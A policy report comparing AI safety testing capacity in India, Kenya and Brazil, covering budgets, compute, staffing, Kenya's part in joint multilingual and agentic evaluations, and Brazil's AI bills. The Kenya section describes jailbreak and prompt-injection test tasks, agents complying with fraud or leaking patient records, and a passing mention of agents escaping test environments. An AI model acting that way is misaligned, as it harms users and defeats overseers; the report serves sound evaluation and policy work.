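In its first year, the entire mission spent slightly less than the safety pillar is due to receive over five years. For 2026–27, the IT ministry again asked for ₹2,000 crore and got half. Even if the mission spends the full ₹800 crore for its second year and ₹1,000 crore for its third, it will have used about 18% of its five-year allocation. If every pillar received the same percentage of its allocation, safety would have had roughly ₹3.6 crore ($400,000) over those three years, but nothing published shows how the money was divided.

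The finance ministry cut the IT ministry's budget in the middle of 2025–26 because spending had been low in the first half of the year. The IT ministry told the committee that the early work was setting up institutions, consulting and writing guidelines, and that spending had since picked up. According to ThePrint, the committee was worried that the IT ministry had failed to persuade the finance ministry to provide enough money. Both accounts may be true, since a ministry that doesn't spend its budget is in a weak position to ask for more.

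A lack of money does not easily explain why the safety allocation is so small. In 2025–26 the finance ministry cut ₹1,200 crore from the mission, almost 60 times the five-year allocation for safety. Doubling that allocation would take another 0.2% of the mission's total budget. The government also pays for testing in other fields, with ₹169 crore for the IT ministry's Standardisation Testing and Quality Certification organisation in 2026–27 alone and ₹269 crore for its cyber-security body, CERT-In.

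Slow administration explains some of the delay. The Data Protection Board, another new body under the same ministry, had a budget of ₹5 crore for 2025–26 and had spent none of it by the end of December. The ministry seems slow to start new bodies in general, and is probably not hostile to the safety institute in particular. A larger allocation might have gone unspent for a year or two.

But administration doesn't explain the original 0.2%, which was a choice. The mission spends on what politicians can show to voters and investors. Financial Express' *58 centres of excellence, 543 data and AI labs* (2026) reports that the government has approved these centres and labs across the country. The mission has also selected 20 Indian AI models for support. AIGEG, the senior advisory group, wants to fund selected uses of AI that will produce results within 12 to 18 months, with priority for health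 care, agriculture and education. A testing body does badly by that standard because much of its success is in preventing harm, which is hard to show.

The government defends these priorities by saying that it concentrates on applications and models suited to people's needs, and it sees no reason to slow the country's AI efforts (Shinde, 2026, *As AI agents grow more autonomous, India faces a safety-regulation test*). India mostly uses models that others have built, so a tool that helps a rural clinic may well do more good than another study of a foreign chatbot. But this argument is weakened by the fact that, within the mission, safety competes for money with GPU subsidies and startup finance rather than with clinics. A respectable testing team would cost a very small part of either.

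### Can the institute use the national GPUs?

Private companies own most of the hardware behind the compute pillar. The government has approved 15 providers and subsidises their prices, so users pay about ₹65 ($0.72) for a GPU-hour. Financial Express puts the pool at more than 45,000 GPUs by June 2026 and quotes an official statement that it serves startups, academia and public institutions. By that description, the institute should qualify as a public institution and the universities that host its cells as academia. But the official accounts mention no reserved share or priority for safety testing, whereas the British institute has priority on public supercomputers.

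If spent entirely on computing at ₹65 per GPU-hour, the pillar's average annual budget would buy about 630,000 GPU-hours, enough to run 72 GPUs all year. Many evaluations need much less. The roughly 20 GPU-hours used in the Ugandan speech-recognition study would cost about ₹1,300, or $14, at the Indian price.

Safety testers also wouldn't have to displace other users. Financial Express quotes a report that nearly 80% of the GPUs are idle. By the end of July 2026 the mission had approved 9.3 million GPU-hours for 237 projects, which is about what 45,000 GPUs could supply in nine days. The approved hours may not cover all use of the pool, so they don't measure how busy it is. If the government set aside 1% of that amount for safety, the institute would have 93,000 GPU-hours, which would cost it about ₹0.6 crore ($67,000) at the subsidised rate.

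At present the compute subsidy mostly goes to companies and universities that build models. The Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, reports that more than ₹1,100 crore in compute subsidies has been disbursed, over 85% of it to Indian generative AI. But that total is four times what the whole mission had spent by the end of 2025, so the government had presumably approved most of the money without yet paying it.

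Cheap GPUs would let an Indian team study open-weight models at a price in rupees, but they wouldn't help it test closed ones.

India has more influence over the models it subsidises. In return for GPU time, the government could require developers to let the institute test these models before release. This arrangement would provide most of what Adan and colleagues call infrastructure authority for those tests. The director's job description partly allows for this, since it includes coordinating safety with the mission's work on computing and models. But the institute would need staff to run the tests, and a GPU subsidy doesn't provide them.

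### What hub and spoke saves, and what it leaves out

The hub-and-spoke model suits India partly because universities already have laboratories, students and researchers with permanent posts. The government can fund individual projects without paying for a building and a full staff, or creating a special civil service pay scale for engineers. Partners in different states can also supply speakers of different languages, which would be difficult for a single office in New Delhi. Work can begin early, as it did on the first eight projects.

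Spreading the budget across universities makes it harder to get a result at short notice. If a developer releases a new model on a Monday, a minister may want to know by Friday whether it gives dangerous medical advice in Tamil. A university team with a three-year grant for machine unlearning has no duty to drop its research and find out. Its researchers need publications, and journals are far more likely to publish a new method than another run of an old test. When the grant ends, the research assistants who know how the software works may leave.

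Different cells can also produce results that aren't comparable. If a team in Chennai and a team in Delhi use different prompts and scoring rules, a difference between their Tamil and Hindi results may have nothing to do with the model. Someone at the hub has to set a common method and check that the partners follow it. A company that hesitates to show an unreleased model to one government office will also be even more reluctant to send it to a dozen campuses. Companies and startups can apply to run cells, so some partners may have conflicts of interest. The hub would at least have to stop them from testing their own or their competitors' products.

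Hub and spoke can still work, but the hub needs a standing team, even if a small one. In an invented example, 12 people who cost ₹4 million ($44,000) each a year would cost ₹48 million (₹4.8 crore) in total. That is more than the safety pillar's annual average, even before any money goes to universities, but less than half a percent of the mission's budget for 2026–27. The central team could then repeat the important tests, while the partners did the slower research and supplied language and specialist knowledge. India has started with the partners' projects and left the central team until last.

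### The calls of autumn 2026

In September and October 2026, after AI agents had escaped from test environments at American companies, several Indian specialists asked for more. Chaudhuri makes the fullest case for the institute in the Hindustan Times. He writes that no Indian body, public or private, is dedicated solely to testing the models that reach Indian users. He argues that the armed forces also need someone other than the seller to test the systems they buy. He expects the leading AI companies and the established institutes to write standards soon, and thinks India will have little influence over those standards unless it brings its own evidence. If India moves quickly, it could become the first trusted country in the Global South to set benchmarks for others.

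Chaudhuri compares the institute's importance to that of India's Atomic Energy Commission and its space agency, and wants a leader of similar stature. The comparison is useful mainly because it shows what the Indian state can build when it makes something a priority. A testing institute would cost a tiny fraction as much, because it needs no reactors or rockets.

Others want binding rules. Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer of the testing company AiEnsured, told Shinde that India needs an independent regulator able to demand tests, investigate incidents and delay a release. His company could gain business from such rules, though his argument doesn't depend on that. *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire* (Ravindran and Joshi, 2026) calls for independent checks of AI systems and tiered rules on access to them. B. Ravindran sits on the government's expert committee, so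 the demand for independent checks also comes from inside the advisory system. Even with legal powers, a regulator would have to find the same testers that an advisory institute needs.

The government still takes a gradual approach, and its AI governance guidelines of November 2025 rely on existing laws and voluntary measures. On 7 October 2026 Sudeep Shrivastava, the mission's chief operating officer, said there was a dire need for proper regulation and guardrails, and that India should help write international rules. He also described innovation as one of the mission's main priorities. According to Business Standard, he said the 13 projects were in place and the mission intended to add more once the institute was formally constituted.

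## Kenya: taking part in joint tests that others run

India's government has set aside money and computing for AI but has not yet hired people to test it. Kenya, also a lower-middle-income country, has a team that took part in two international evaluations in 2025 and wrote fraud scenarios for one of them. Other institutes ran the models both times. Kenya may have lacked the means to run them itself, or it may have taken on a different part of the work.

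### An institute with few public details

Philip Thigo, Kenya's Special Envoy on Technology, represented the country when the international network of AI safety institutes launched in November 2024 (Kenya News Agency, *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*). His post is in the Office of the President (UN Economic and Social Council, *Philip Thigo bio*, 2025). President William Ruto appointed him in March 2024. In *What Kenya gets right on AI governance*, Opoku calls the two years after the appointment a masterclass in strategic positioning and presents Kenya as a model for the rest of Africa.

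Good diplomacy probably helped Kenya get its seat, but a testing body also needs a host office, staff and money. It is hard to find a law or order that created the institute, the name of its host office, the size of its staff or its budget. The envoy's role suggests a link to the president's office, but this is a guess. *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 review of Kenyan AI governance by CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University, covers the strategy, the draft policies and the proposed law but does not mention the institute.

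The best evidence that the institute has staff is that the two evaluation reports appear to credit the same four Kenyan contributors. These contributors aren't necessarily employees, though four people could make up a small evaluation team. Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) list one of the four under a different organisation, AI Action Lab, so the institute may rely partly on people with other jobs. Adan and colleagues say the institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate but cite no source for either.

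A 2026 bill would create another body with similar work, the Office of the AI Commissioner. According to the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest* (2026), the office would assess the risks of AI systems, audit whether they comply with the rules and monitor them once they are on the market. It would also enforce the law, which an advisory institute can't do. The commissioner would need the same kind of testers as the institute, so the bill could either give the present team a basis in law or create a competitor for its staff.

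### Foreign grants and a new Cabinet committee

In its National AI Strategy for 2025–2030, launched in March 2025, Kenya's government aims to turn the country from a consumer of AI into a net exporter of home-grown systems. It also acknowledges that the country has too few advanced AI experts and too little investment in local research. In *Shaping the national discourse on artificial intelligence*, Thiga (2026) finds that most of the money for AI research in Kenya comes from foreign governments and multinational companies. The National Research Fund, the main domestic public funder, issued a call for AI proposals in 2025, but it is often outspent by foreign funders such as the UK-Kenya AI Challenge Fund, Google and Canada's International Development Research Centre.

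These grants affect the safety institute's potential partners, though they don't show who funds the institute itself. If Kenya copied India and gave much of its testing to universities, it would depend on research groups that rely largely on foreign grants. Some of that money comes from companies whose models need testing. Google, for example, invests in AI education and research in Kenya, and its open-weight model Gemma 2 was one of the two that the network tested in Kiswahili in early 2025. Nothing suggests that this influenced the Kenyan results, but a research group might hesitate to publish a harsh finding about a company that pays for its students.

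Neither Thiga nor CIPIT says how much the government plans to spend on the strategy or on testing.

On 30 June 2026 the Cabinet created a Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence to steer the strategy, coordinate policy between ministries, promote innovation, productivity, better public services and jobs, and put safeguards in place. CIPIT thinks the committee could settle which body does what and with which resources. The institute could benefit from that, since it needs a recognised parent office and a line in the budget. But it would compete with many other bodies. The draft national AI policy alone proposes a steering committee, a statutory council, a secretariat in the ICT ministry and several technical working groups. Kenya is short of AI specialists, and these bodies could easily take up the time of the few people able to run an evaluation.

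### From a pilot to agents that commit fraud

The network had published three joint testing exercises by October 2026. In these exercises, several national institutes divide the work of designing, running and analysing an evaluation.

The first joint test was a pilot in November 2024. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, on three benchmarks. The American institute ran one of these in 14 languages and found that the model did much better in English than in Swahili or Yoruba. Other members gave "input", but, as Adan and colleagues point out, the pilot report doesn't name them. Kenya's part, if any, is therefore unknown.

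The second exercise, in February 2025, included a multilingual strand that Singapore led. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes tested Gemma 2 and Mistral Large in ten languages. The tests started from 699 English prompts: 251 attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions (jailbreaks), 148 about privacy, and 100 each about violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts or checked machine translations of them. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages on Moonshot, its open-source test platform, and a third language model judged whether each answer was acceptable. Human reviewers from the institutes also judged the answers, and their verdict counted when they disagreed with the model.

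Kenya reviewed the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis. Its reviewers found answers that mixed Kiswahili with English, repeated the question or dealt with a different one. One answer contained both a refusal to reveal a secret word and the word itself. Across the ten languages, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%. In Kiswahili, however, the gap between the two reached 31 percentage points in some categories, and at least one of them handled only about half of the jailbreak prompts acceptably. A Kenyan company choosing between these models couldn't have learned this from the English results.

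The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents, which can use software tools as well as write answers. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on two strands, one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, led by Singapore, and one on cybersecurity, led by the United Kingdom. In the first strand, the institutes gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Model A was large and closed, and Model B was smaller and open-weight.

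In some tasks, the user asked for something plainly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the request was innocent, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or data to a stranger. A third group was risky only if the agent was careless, such as a request to post several tweets, one of which contained a password. The tools were simulated. An agent passed a harmful task only if it refused outright, so stopping halfway counted as a failure.

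Most of the tasks came from existing benchmarks. Kenya wrote ten new ones on fraud, such as phishing and impersonation, along with the simulated tools they needed. These ten tasks made up roughly an eighth of the fraud tasks. The institutes translated the task set into the other languages, so the tests in Japanese, French and Farsi also included risks that Kenyan staff had chosen.

Singapore ran the Kenyan tasks along with the rest, but Kenyan reviewers made the human judgments behind the published pass rates for Kiswahili. They used pass and fail categories and an annotation guide that Singapore supplied.

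In Kiswahili, Model A passed 50.6% of the tasks and Model B passed 19.9%. Their combined pass rate was 35.3%, compared with about 40% in English. Model B often switched to English and complied more often with requests involving phishing and impersonation. Model A was safer, but it handed over patient records for "research purposes" without checking who was asking.

Model A passed all 13 fraud tasks with hidden instructions in Kiswahili, but only about 31% of the English versions and 8% of the Mandarin ones, according to the Australian analysis in the same report. It would be surprising if safeguards worked perfectly in Kiswahili and poorly in English, so the cause may be a translated tool that didn't work or a different interpretation of the pass rule. The obvious next step would be to rerun those 13 tasks, since each model was run only once in each language, but nothing in the public record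 shows that Kenya could do this.

### How often the automated scorers disagreed with people

Human review is slow, so institutes would like models to do more of it. Both exercises measured how often a model acting as judge disagreed with human reviewers. In the multilingual exercise, Vij and colleagues found the following rates.

| Language | Disagreement between automated judge and human reviewers |
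|---|---|
| Cantonese, English, Kiswahili, Malay | 5% or less |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Japanese | 18.9% |

Kiswahili was therefore among the better languages in this exercise, but the Kenyan reviewers still found basic mistakes. The judge recorded one answer as "no refusal" although it opened with *Samahani, siwezi*, which means "Sorry, I can't".

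In the agentic exercise, by contrast, disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili in most categories. The exercise used two judges, a large closed model (Judge C) and a smaller open-weight model whose developer claims support only for English (Judge D). The Kenyan and Korean institutes published comparable breakdowns.

| Language and risk | Judge C | Judge D |
|---|---|---|
| Kiswahili, fraud | 30.1% | 37.9% |
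| Kiswahili, sensitive information | 45.2% | 45.2% |
| Korean, fraud | 8.6% | 15.7% |
| Korean, sensitive information | 24.8% | 28.5% |

Across all Kiswahili tasks, Judge C disagreed with the Kenyan reviewers 37.7% of the time and Judge D 41.6%. (The main text of Seah and colleagues gives 36% as Judge C's highest rate in any language, slightly below the Kenyan figure.) The reviewers failed nearly two-thirds of the Kiswahili responses, so failing every response without reading it would have produced a disagreement rate of only about 35%, lower than either model's.

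The judges' errors also depended on which agent they were assessing. On Kiswahili fraud tasks, Judge D disagreed with people about 22% of Model A's responses and 53% of Model B's. Model B often asked for more information instead of refusing, and the judges had trouble deciding whether that counted as going along with the request. An institute that used such a judge to compare two models in Kiswahili could badly misjudge how much they differ in safety, and possibly which is safer.

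Part of the jump between the exercises may come from a change in procedure. Japan's institute noted that reviewers in the multilingual exercise could see the automated verdicts while they worked, and it recommended hiding them. Singapore kept the automated verdicts off the main annotation sheet for the agentic exercise. People tend to drift towards an answer they can see, so some of the agreement in the earlier exercise may have been artificial. Agents are also harder to judge, because the scorer has to follow a chain of actions as well as read the final reply.

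Kenya's reviewers did work that the software could not replace. Their institute recommends paying for more annotators fluent in Swahili and tuning the automated judges for the language. It could start the tuning with its reviews of the 312 Swahili responses, which could also be used to check future judges.

### Sorting the roles of ten institutes

Adan and colleagues use the exercises to ask who controls an evaluation. Their framework has four parts: power, access, adequacy and independence. Power covers the two kinds of control introduced earlier, design authority over the tests and infrastructure authority over the resources. Access covers the terms on which an evaluator can use those resources, including for how long. Adequacy is whether the test is rigorous and fits the place it is meant to inform. Independence means the evaluator can choose its targets, publish what it finds and keep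 going without anyone else's approval.

They also distinguish two kinds of design authority. An institute with framework authority decides what counts as harm, which measures to use and how to score the results. An institute with only content authority supplies tasks, data or languages within rules that others have set. Kenya gained content authority between the second and third exercises, but Singapore kept most of the framework authority in the fraud and leakage strand.

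An evaluator has infrastructure authority if a provider can't take its resources away at will. One that rents computers with a research grant has this authority until the grant runs out, while one that uses free credits the provider can cancel has only partial authority. In the joint exercises, the researchers looked at whether an institute had run models itself or had worked on results from another institute.

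They then made one record for each institute in each exercise. Ten institutes and three exercises would give 30 records, but the United States skipped the third exercise, which leaves 29. Each record notes what the institute designed and whether it ran any models. An institute that led an exercise or a strand counts as a lead. One that didn't lead but ran models counts as executing, and one that did neither but had another documented role counts as contributing.

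Seven of the 29 records are empty, because the pilot report names only its three leads. The comparison therefore rests on 22 documented roles.

| Institute | Pilot | Second exercise | Third exercise | Exercises in which it led or designed new parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Lead | Lead | Lead | 3 |
| United Kingdom | Lead | Lead | Lead | 3 |
| United States | Lead | Contributing | Did not take part | 1 |
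| Japan | Not documented | Lead | Contributing | 1 |
| Australia | Not documented | Executing | Executing | 2 |
| France | Not documented | Contributing | Executing | 2 |
| South Korea | Not documented | Contributing | Executing | 1 |
| EU AI Office | Not documented | Contributing | Executing | 0 |
| Canada | Not documented | Contributing | Contributing | 0 |
| Kenya | Not documented | Contributing | Contributing | 1 |

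Every institute that led an exercise or strand also ran models in it. It is easier to organise a test on a platform you already operate, so an institute without a working platform will struggle to become one of the leads, which write the annotation guides and set the measures.

The researchers rate Kenya's independence as "none" in the multilingual exercise and "minimal" in the agentic one. They classify both as "extractive collaboration", their term for cases where others hold the infrastructure and most or all of the design authority. The label seems too harsh for the agentic exercise, because it puts Kenya, whose staff wrote tasks, judged the results and were credited as authors, in the same category as hospitals that supplied ultrasound scans for a study in Barcelona. Canada's two roles would also count as extractive collaboration under the same rules, yet few people would say that Singapore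 was exploiting Canada. "No documented control" would describe the records without implying who benefited.

### Did Kenya's role follow from its poverty?

National income does not seem to explain the bottom row of the table. Kenya, the network's only member from a developing economy, has no recorded model run, but neither does Canada, which is a rich country. Canada's staff translated and reviewed responses in Cantonese and Farsi and helped to analyse the cybersecurity results, much as Kenya's did. Japan, also a rich country, ran its own tests in the second exercise but has no recorded run in the third.

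Chance alone could produce the same pattern. Seven institutes took part in the second exercise without leading it, and six of them have no recorded model run. In the third exercise, three of the seven institutes that weren't leads have no recorded run. If the network had assigned the work at random, an institute that led neither exercise would have had a 6/7 × 3/7 chance, or about 37%, of never running a model. Six institutes led neither, so we would expect about two without a run, and there were two, Canada and Kenya. The network didn't assign the work at random, and the numbers are tiny, so the calculation shows only that we don't need poverty to explain the pattern.

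Adan and colleagues give some evidence that points the other way. Four institutes that weren't leads contributed substantially to the design of the agentic exercise: Australia, France, South Korea and Kenya. All but Kenya also ran models. France tried a different scoring prompt on a model it hosted itself, and South Korea tested open-weight models of several sizes. An institute that writes new tasks would normally want to try them out, so the lack of a run is more noticeable for Kenya than for Canada. But this is only one case, and the published reports may leave out some work because they describe the leads' work more fully than the participants'.

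The researchers say that documents can't show whether either country chose its role. Kenya may have offered to run tests when no such role was available, or its staff may have preferred to spend their time on tasks and languages that nobody else could cover. The researchers plan to interview participants, which should help answer this question.

A shortage of computing alone is a weak explanation, because the exercises were small. The full multilingual set has 699 prompts, so two models produce 1,398 answers in one language. If a rented server needed 30 seconds for each answer, it would finish in under 12 hours. A human reviewer who spent three minutes on each would need about 70 hours, or nearly nine working days. Both speeds are assumed, but they would have to be far off for the computing to take longer than the review. Kenya could also repeat this test without anyone's permission, because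 both models are open-weight and Singapore has published the prompts and the Moonshot platform.

Kenya would need someone who can set up the platform, keep it working and notice when a translated tool has broken. That person's salary is one of the fixed costs, and nobody outside the government knows whether the institute has anyone who can do this work. If it doesn't, it couldn't run the tests even with free GPU time.

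A joint exercise costs less when one institute runs all the tests, and the results are easier to compare. But this division of labour affects the two countries differently. Canada loses little by leaving the runs to Singapore if it can test models at home, while Kenya, if it has no platform of its own, is left with a published report and cannot check whether the next version of a model has the same faults.

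### Conditions for a fairer exercise

Adan and colleagues turn their framework into five conditions for joint exercises and check Kenya's part in the agentic exercise against them.

| Condition | Kenya in the agentic exercise |
|---|---|
| Each participant leads at least one category of harm or family of tasks, including its measures and scoring | Partly met: Kenya wrote tasks but led no strand and did not set the scoring |
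| Each participant gets model access and computing directly, not only through the lead's platform | Not met |
| Participants receive written terms for access, which last several years and cover renewal | No public evidence |
| Tasks reflect risks in the participants' countries, and the organisers check automated judges in each language | Partly met: the exercise included Kenyan tasks, but the judges did badly in Kiswahili |
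| Participants may publish separately and keep using the data and tools they helped to build | Partly met: Kenyan staff are co-authors, but no document gives them a right to rerun the tests |

The last three conditions would cost little. The third and fifth mostly require agreeing on a few pages of terms. For the fourth, the institutes already review responses by hand in each language, so they could reject any judge whose ratings differ too often from those of the human reviewers. A limit of 15% disagreement, for example, would have ruled out both judges for Kiswahili in the agentic exercise.

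The first condition is harder to meet in a single exercise. Nine institutes took part in July 2025. If each had led a category as large as the 77-task fraud category, every language would have needed 693 tasks instead of 156, giving translators and reviewers more than four times as much work. Smaller categories would avoid this, but Seah and colleagues already considered 156 tasks too few for firm statistical conclusions. Rotating the lead from one exercise to the next would be more practical. Kenya could lead a strand on mobile-money fraud one year, with Singapore's engineers helping to run it, and another member could take over the next year.

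Direct access to models and computing is the most expensive condition, at least if each institute builds its own platform. A cheaper option would be for Kenyan staff to have accounts on Singapore's platform and start their own runs within an agreed budget. They would learn to operate the platform and could rerun a test that gave a suspicious result. Singapore could still close the accounts, so by the researchers' definition Kenya would gain only partial infrastructure authority. That seems a reasonable first step for an institute that may have four people.

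The network could also formally divide its membership into tiers to reflect the different work members do. Full members might run tests and vote on methods, while associates contributed tasks, languages and reviewers. Countries with no platform could then join sooner, which might have helped in July 2025, when the network tested agents in Hindi and Telugu without an Indian member. But tiers based on who can run models would probably put Kenya in the lower one, where it would have less say over scoring than it has now. To avoid that, the network would have to give associates a vote on any test in their own languages and a funded route to full membership.

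## Brazil: giving the work to an existing regulator

Brazil, unlike India and Kenya, has no AI safety institute. Its government wants the data protection authority, the Agência Nacional de Proteção de Dados (ANPD), to take on AI as well. The ANPD already has offices, inspectors and legal powers. But it began with no permanent staff of its own, and it has so far worked on personal data and, since 2025, children's safety online.

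### A law that is still waiting for a vote

The Senate approved a general AI law, PL 2338/2023, in 2024, and the Chamber of Deputies has had it since March 2025. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, put off the vote until he had an agreement with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). A month later, Congress postponed it again, until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026).

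The elections are now over, and the bill still has no date for a vote. The Rio Times' *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026), an automatically produced article based on the Chamber's record, reported on 5 November that the deputy in charge of the committee's opinion since May 2025 had yet to file it. If the Chamber changes the Senate's text, the bill has to go back to the Senate.

Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026) counted 37 bills attached to the main AI bill at the start of October. One rival, PL 762/2026, would concentrate on sectors where a mistake can take lives or deprive people of rights or essential services, according to Diniz and Garcia Redondo's *Regular a inteligência artificial sem sufocar o futuro* (2026).

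In December 2025 the government added its own bill, PL 6237/2025. Brazil's constitution lets only the president propose laws that reorganise the executive, so a court could strike down new duties for ANPD that a senator proposed. CGI.br (2026), the committee that steers Brazil's internet policy, explains in a technical note that the government's bill is meant to avoid this problem.

The two bills give different answers to the question of who coordinates AI oversight. Under PL 2338, ANPD is the competent authority. Under PL 6237, the highest authority is a new Brazilian Council for Artificial Intelligence, made up of the heads of up to five ministries and of ANPD. The council would approve strategic guidelines, and ANPD and the regulators of individual sectors would carry them out. Two advisory committees would sit beside them, one for civil society and business and one for scientists. (CGI.br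 asks for a seat on the first, so it isn't a neutral observer of the design.)

A council of ministers could make it harder for ANPD to test the government's own AI systems. *AI for the Good of All* (2025), Brazil's national AI plan, describes how ministries and agencies plan to use AI to help judge tax cases, predict which pupils will drop out of school and answer questions at consulates. If ANPD found that the dropout-prediction system misjudged poor children, it might have to publish the result while the responsible minister sat on the council above it. Although PL 6237 lets ANPD question public bodies about their high-risk systems and issue recommendations, its officials would need some courage to do so.

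The same plan includes a National AI Institute. Its purpose is advanced research and stronger links with industry, so it isn't a safety institute.

### From 36 posts to a possible 400

ANPD's *Relatório Anual Circunstanciado 2025* (2026) reports that the agency started work in November 2020 as part of the Presidency, which supplied its budget and administration. It had 36 management and advisory posts and no career staff. Everyone who worked there was on loan from another public body. In 2022 it became a separate legal entity, but it still relied on the Presidency, and later on the Ministry of Justice, for administrative support.

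Officials borrowed from other ministries can help a new regulator because they know how to run a procurement or draft a regulation. Borrowing helps less with model testing, because other ministries have few evaluation engineers to lend. Those ministries may also want their staff back.

The government has since tried to give the agency its own workforce in two steps. In 2024 it authorised ANPD to hire up to 213 people on contracts of no more than five years. ANPD spent 2025 on the selection, published the results that November and was calling up candidates by March 2026, as its *Edital nº 6, de 11 de março de 2026* shows. Then, in September 2025, a provisional measure turned the authority into a regulatory agency. Congress made the change permanent with *Lei nº 15.352, de 25 de fevereiro de 2026*, which creates a career in data protection regulation with 200 permanent posts for graduates.

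| Date | Posts or people |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 36 management and advisory posts, all staff on loan |
| 2021 | About 50 people |
| September 2025 | 218 people, including contractors and interns |
| From 2026 | Up to 213 temporary staff, for at most five years each |
| Created by the 2026 law | 200 permanent specialist posts |

The figure for 2021 comes from *Cronologia*, in which the lawyers Palhares and Villela (2026) also estimate that ANPD could have more than 400 staff in 2026. The 213 temporary and 200 permanent posts alone make 413, so the estimate is right about the agency's potential size, but it assumes that ANPD fills nearly all of them. The figure of 218 people comes from slides that ANPD presented to the Chamber. The law also lists 218 posts (200 specialists and 18 management and advisory positions), but the match is a coincidence.

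Another decree, *Decreto nº 12.881, de 18 de março de 2026*, approved a new structure for the agency and moved 66 management and advisory posts to it. These may include the same 18 positions, so adding the announcements together could overstate the growth.

It is harder to say how much money the agency has for AI. *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a 2026 policy brief by Talita Dias for Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies, puts Brazil's initial allocation for AI trust and safety at about $7 million. That isn't ANPD's budget, and the brief doesn't give the period it covers. Dias compares it with $2 million for India, $36.5 million for Canada and $82 million for the American institute. The Indian figure matches that country's five-year safety allocation and the Canadian one roughly matches a five-year commitment, but the American one is about eight times the annual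 budget reported elsewhere. The comparison gets the order of magnitude right for Brazil and India but is too rough for much else.

Even so, Brazil's reform is larger than anything India or Kenya has done for its safety institute. Twelve test engineers, the size of the central team imagined earlier for India, would take up only 6% of the 200 permanent posts. To hire them, the government would only need to set aside a few of those posts, without creating a new organisation.

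The new staff already have plenty of other work, however, and AI duties would add to it. In September 2025, ANPD became responsible for a law on children's safety online, with rules on age checks, parental supervision, games and advertising. Its priorities for 2026 include preparing for that law and becoming a full regulatory agency.

### What the government's bill would add

*Indicação nº 121/2025* (Marques Junior, 2025), a note for the lawyers' institute IAB, reproduces PL 6237 in full. Under the bill, ANPD would write general rules for everyone and act as "residual regulator", regulating AI in any activity that has no regulator of its own. Financial authorities would regulate a bank's credit model. ANPD would probably regulate a general chatbot, since it belongs to no sector.

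| Duty under PL 6237 | What ANPD can build on | What it would need to add |
|---|---|---|
| Write binding rules on disclosure, impact assessments and reports of serious incidents | Lawyers and experience of public consultation | People who can judge what a developer is able to measure |
| Audit high-risk applications, or order others to do so | Inspectors and legal procedures | Test software, computing and evaluation engineers |
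| Designate general-purpose models as "materially relevant" | Little | A way to compare what models can do |
| Accredit institutions that may see data for audits and research | Knowledge of privacy and security | Criteria for a competent tester |
| Define new high-risk uses | Impact analysis and consultation | Evidence of harm in Brazil |

ANPD and the sector authorities would share the work listed in the last row and in the two rows on audits and designation. ANPD would also publish a single list of high-risk uses, monitor transparency in the federal government's high-risk systems and, under the Foreign Ministry's coordination, help represent Brazil in international talks on AI.

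Using an existing regulator saves time. A new institute has to find offices, set up a payroll and establish its authority to request information, and India has spent twenty months on these steps. ANPD already existed, so it could send a company a formal demand soon after the law took effect. Because it interprets the data protection law, ANPD could also tell Brazilian testers in advance which data they may use and how. That could spare them the problem Dias describes in Kenya, where an AI research organisation had to use costly technical workarounds to assess AI safety without breaking local and regional data laws.

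The right-hand column lists most of what makes up an AI safety institute, and PL 6237 provides little of it. The closest it comes to a testing programme is a clause under which federal bodies "may" support infrastructure for evaluating AI safety. The clause specifies no body, amount or date. In their explanatory memorandum, the ministers argue that the state must be ready to curb excesses and reduce risks, but they do not estimate what this would cost.

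Access to models is also uncertain. The bill lets the competition authority, Cade, order developers to open the datasets behind high-risk systems when it investigates a breach of competition law. It also lets ANPD audit high-risk applications but doesn't specify whether an auditor may see a model's internals or use the model before release. According to The Rio Times, it is unsettled whether PL 2338 would bind American developers at all.

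Most of PL 2338 would take effect 730 days after publication, so if it were published on 1 January 2027, most of it would apply from 31 December 2028. PL 6237 would take effect at once. If Congress passed both as they stand, ANPD would have two years to write rules and train staff before it had to enforce most of PL 2338. But temporary staff who arrived in 2026 must leave by 2031, so they would spend about half of their contracts preparing for the law. The agency would do better to put its test engineers in permanent posts.

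### The case for a separate institute

The research institute ITS Rio wrote the fullest proposal for a Brazilian institute, with support from the think tank CEBRI. The proposed "AI Safety and Opportunities Institute" would advise government and industry but have no regulatory role. Neither the state nor companies would control it alone. It would adapt existing methods before inventing new ones, connect Brazilian research groups and work with institutes abroad. Microsoft paid for part of the report, which may be relevant to its recommendation of a body that cannot punish companies.

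Still, there is a good reason to keep testing and punishment separate. Developers control access to their unreleased models, and they might hesitate to volunteer one to an agency that could fine them for what the tests reveal. The EU's AI Office has both functions, but companies can hardly ignore the EU market. Brazil, the third-largest user of ChatGPT, has some of the same leverage, but probably not enough to get early access by demanding it.

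ITS Rio and CEBRI also point to Inmetro, Brazil's national measurement institute, which could supply what ANPD lacks. Inmetro already studies the safety and reliability of AI and has recently opened an AI centre. The American safety institute belongs to a similar agency. Inmetro could run the tests and ANPD could act on the results, which would keep the testers at some distance from the inspectors without a new organisation. The proposal, however, envisages a new institute that would support both Inmetro and ANPD.

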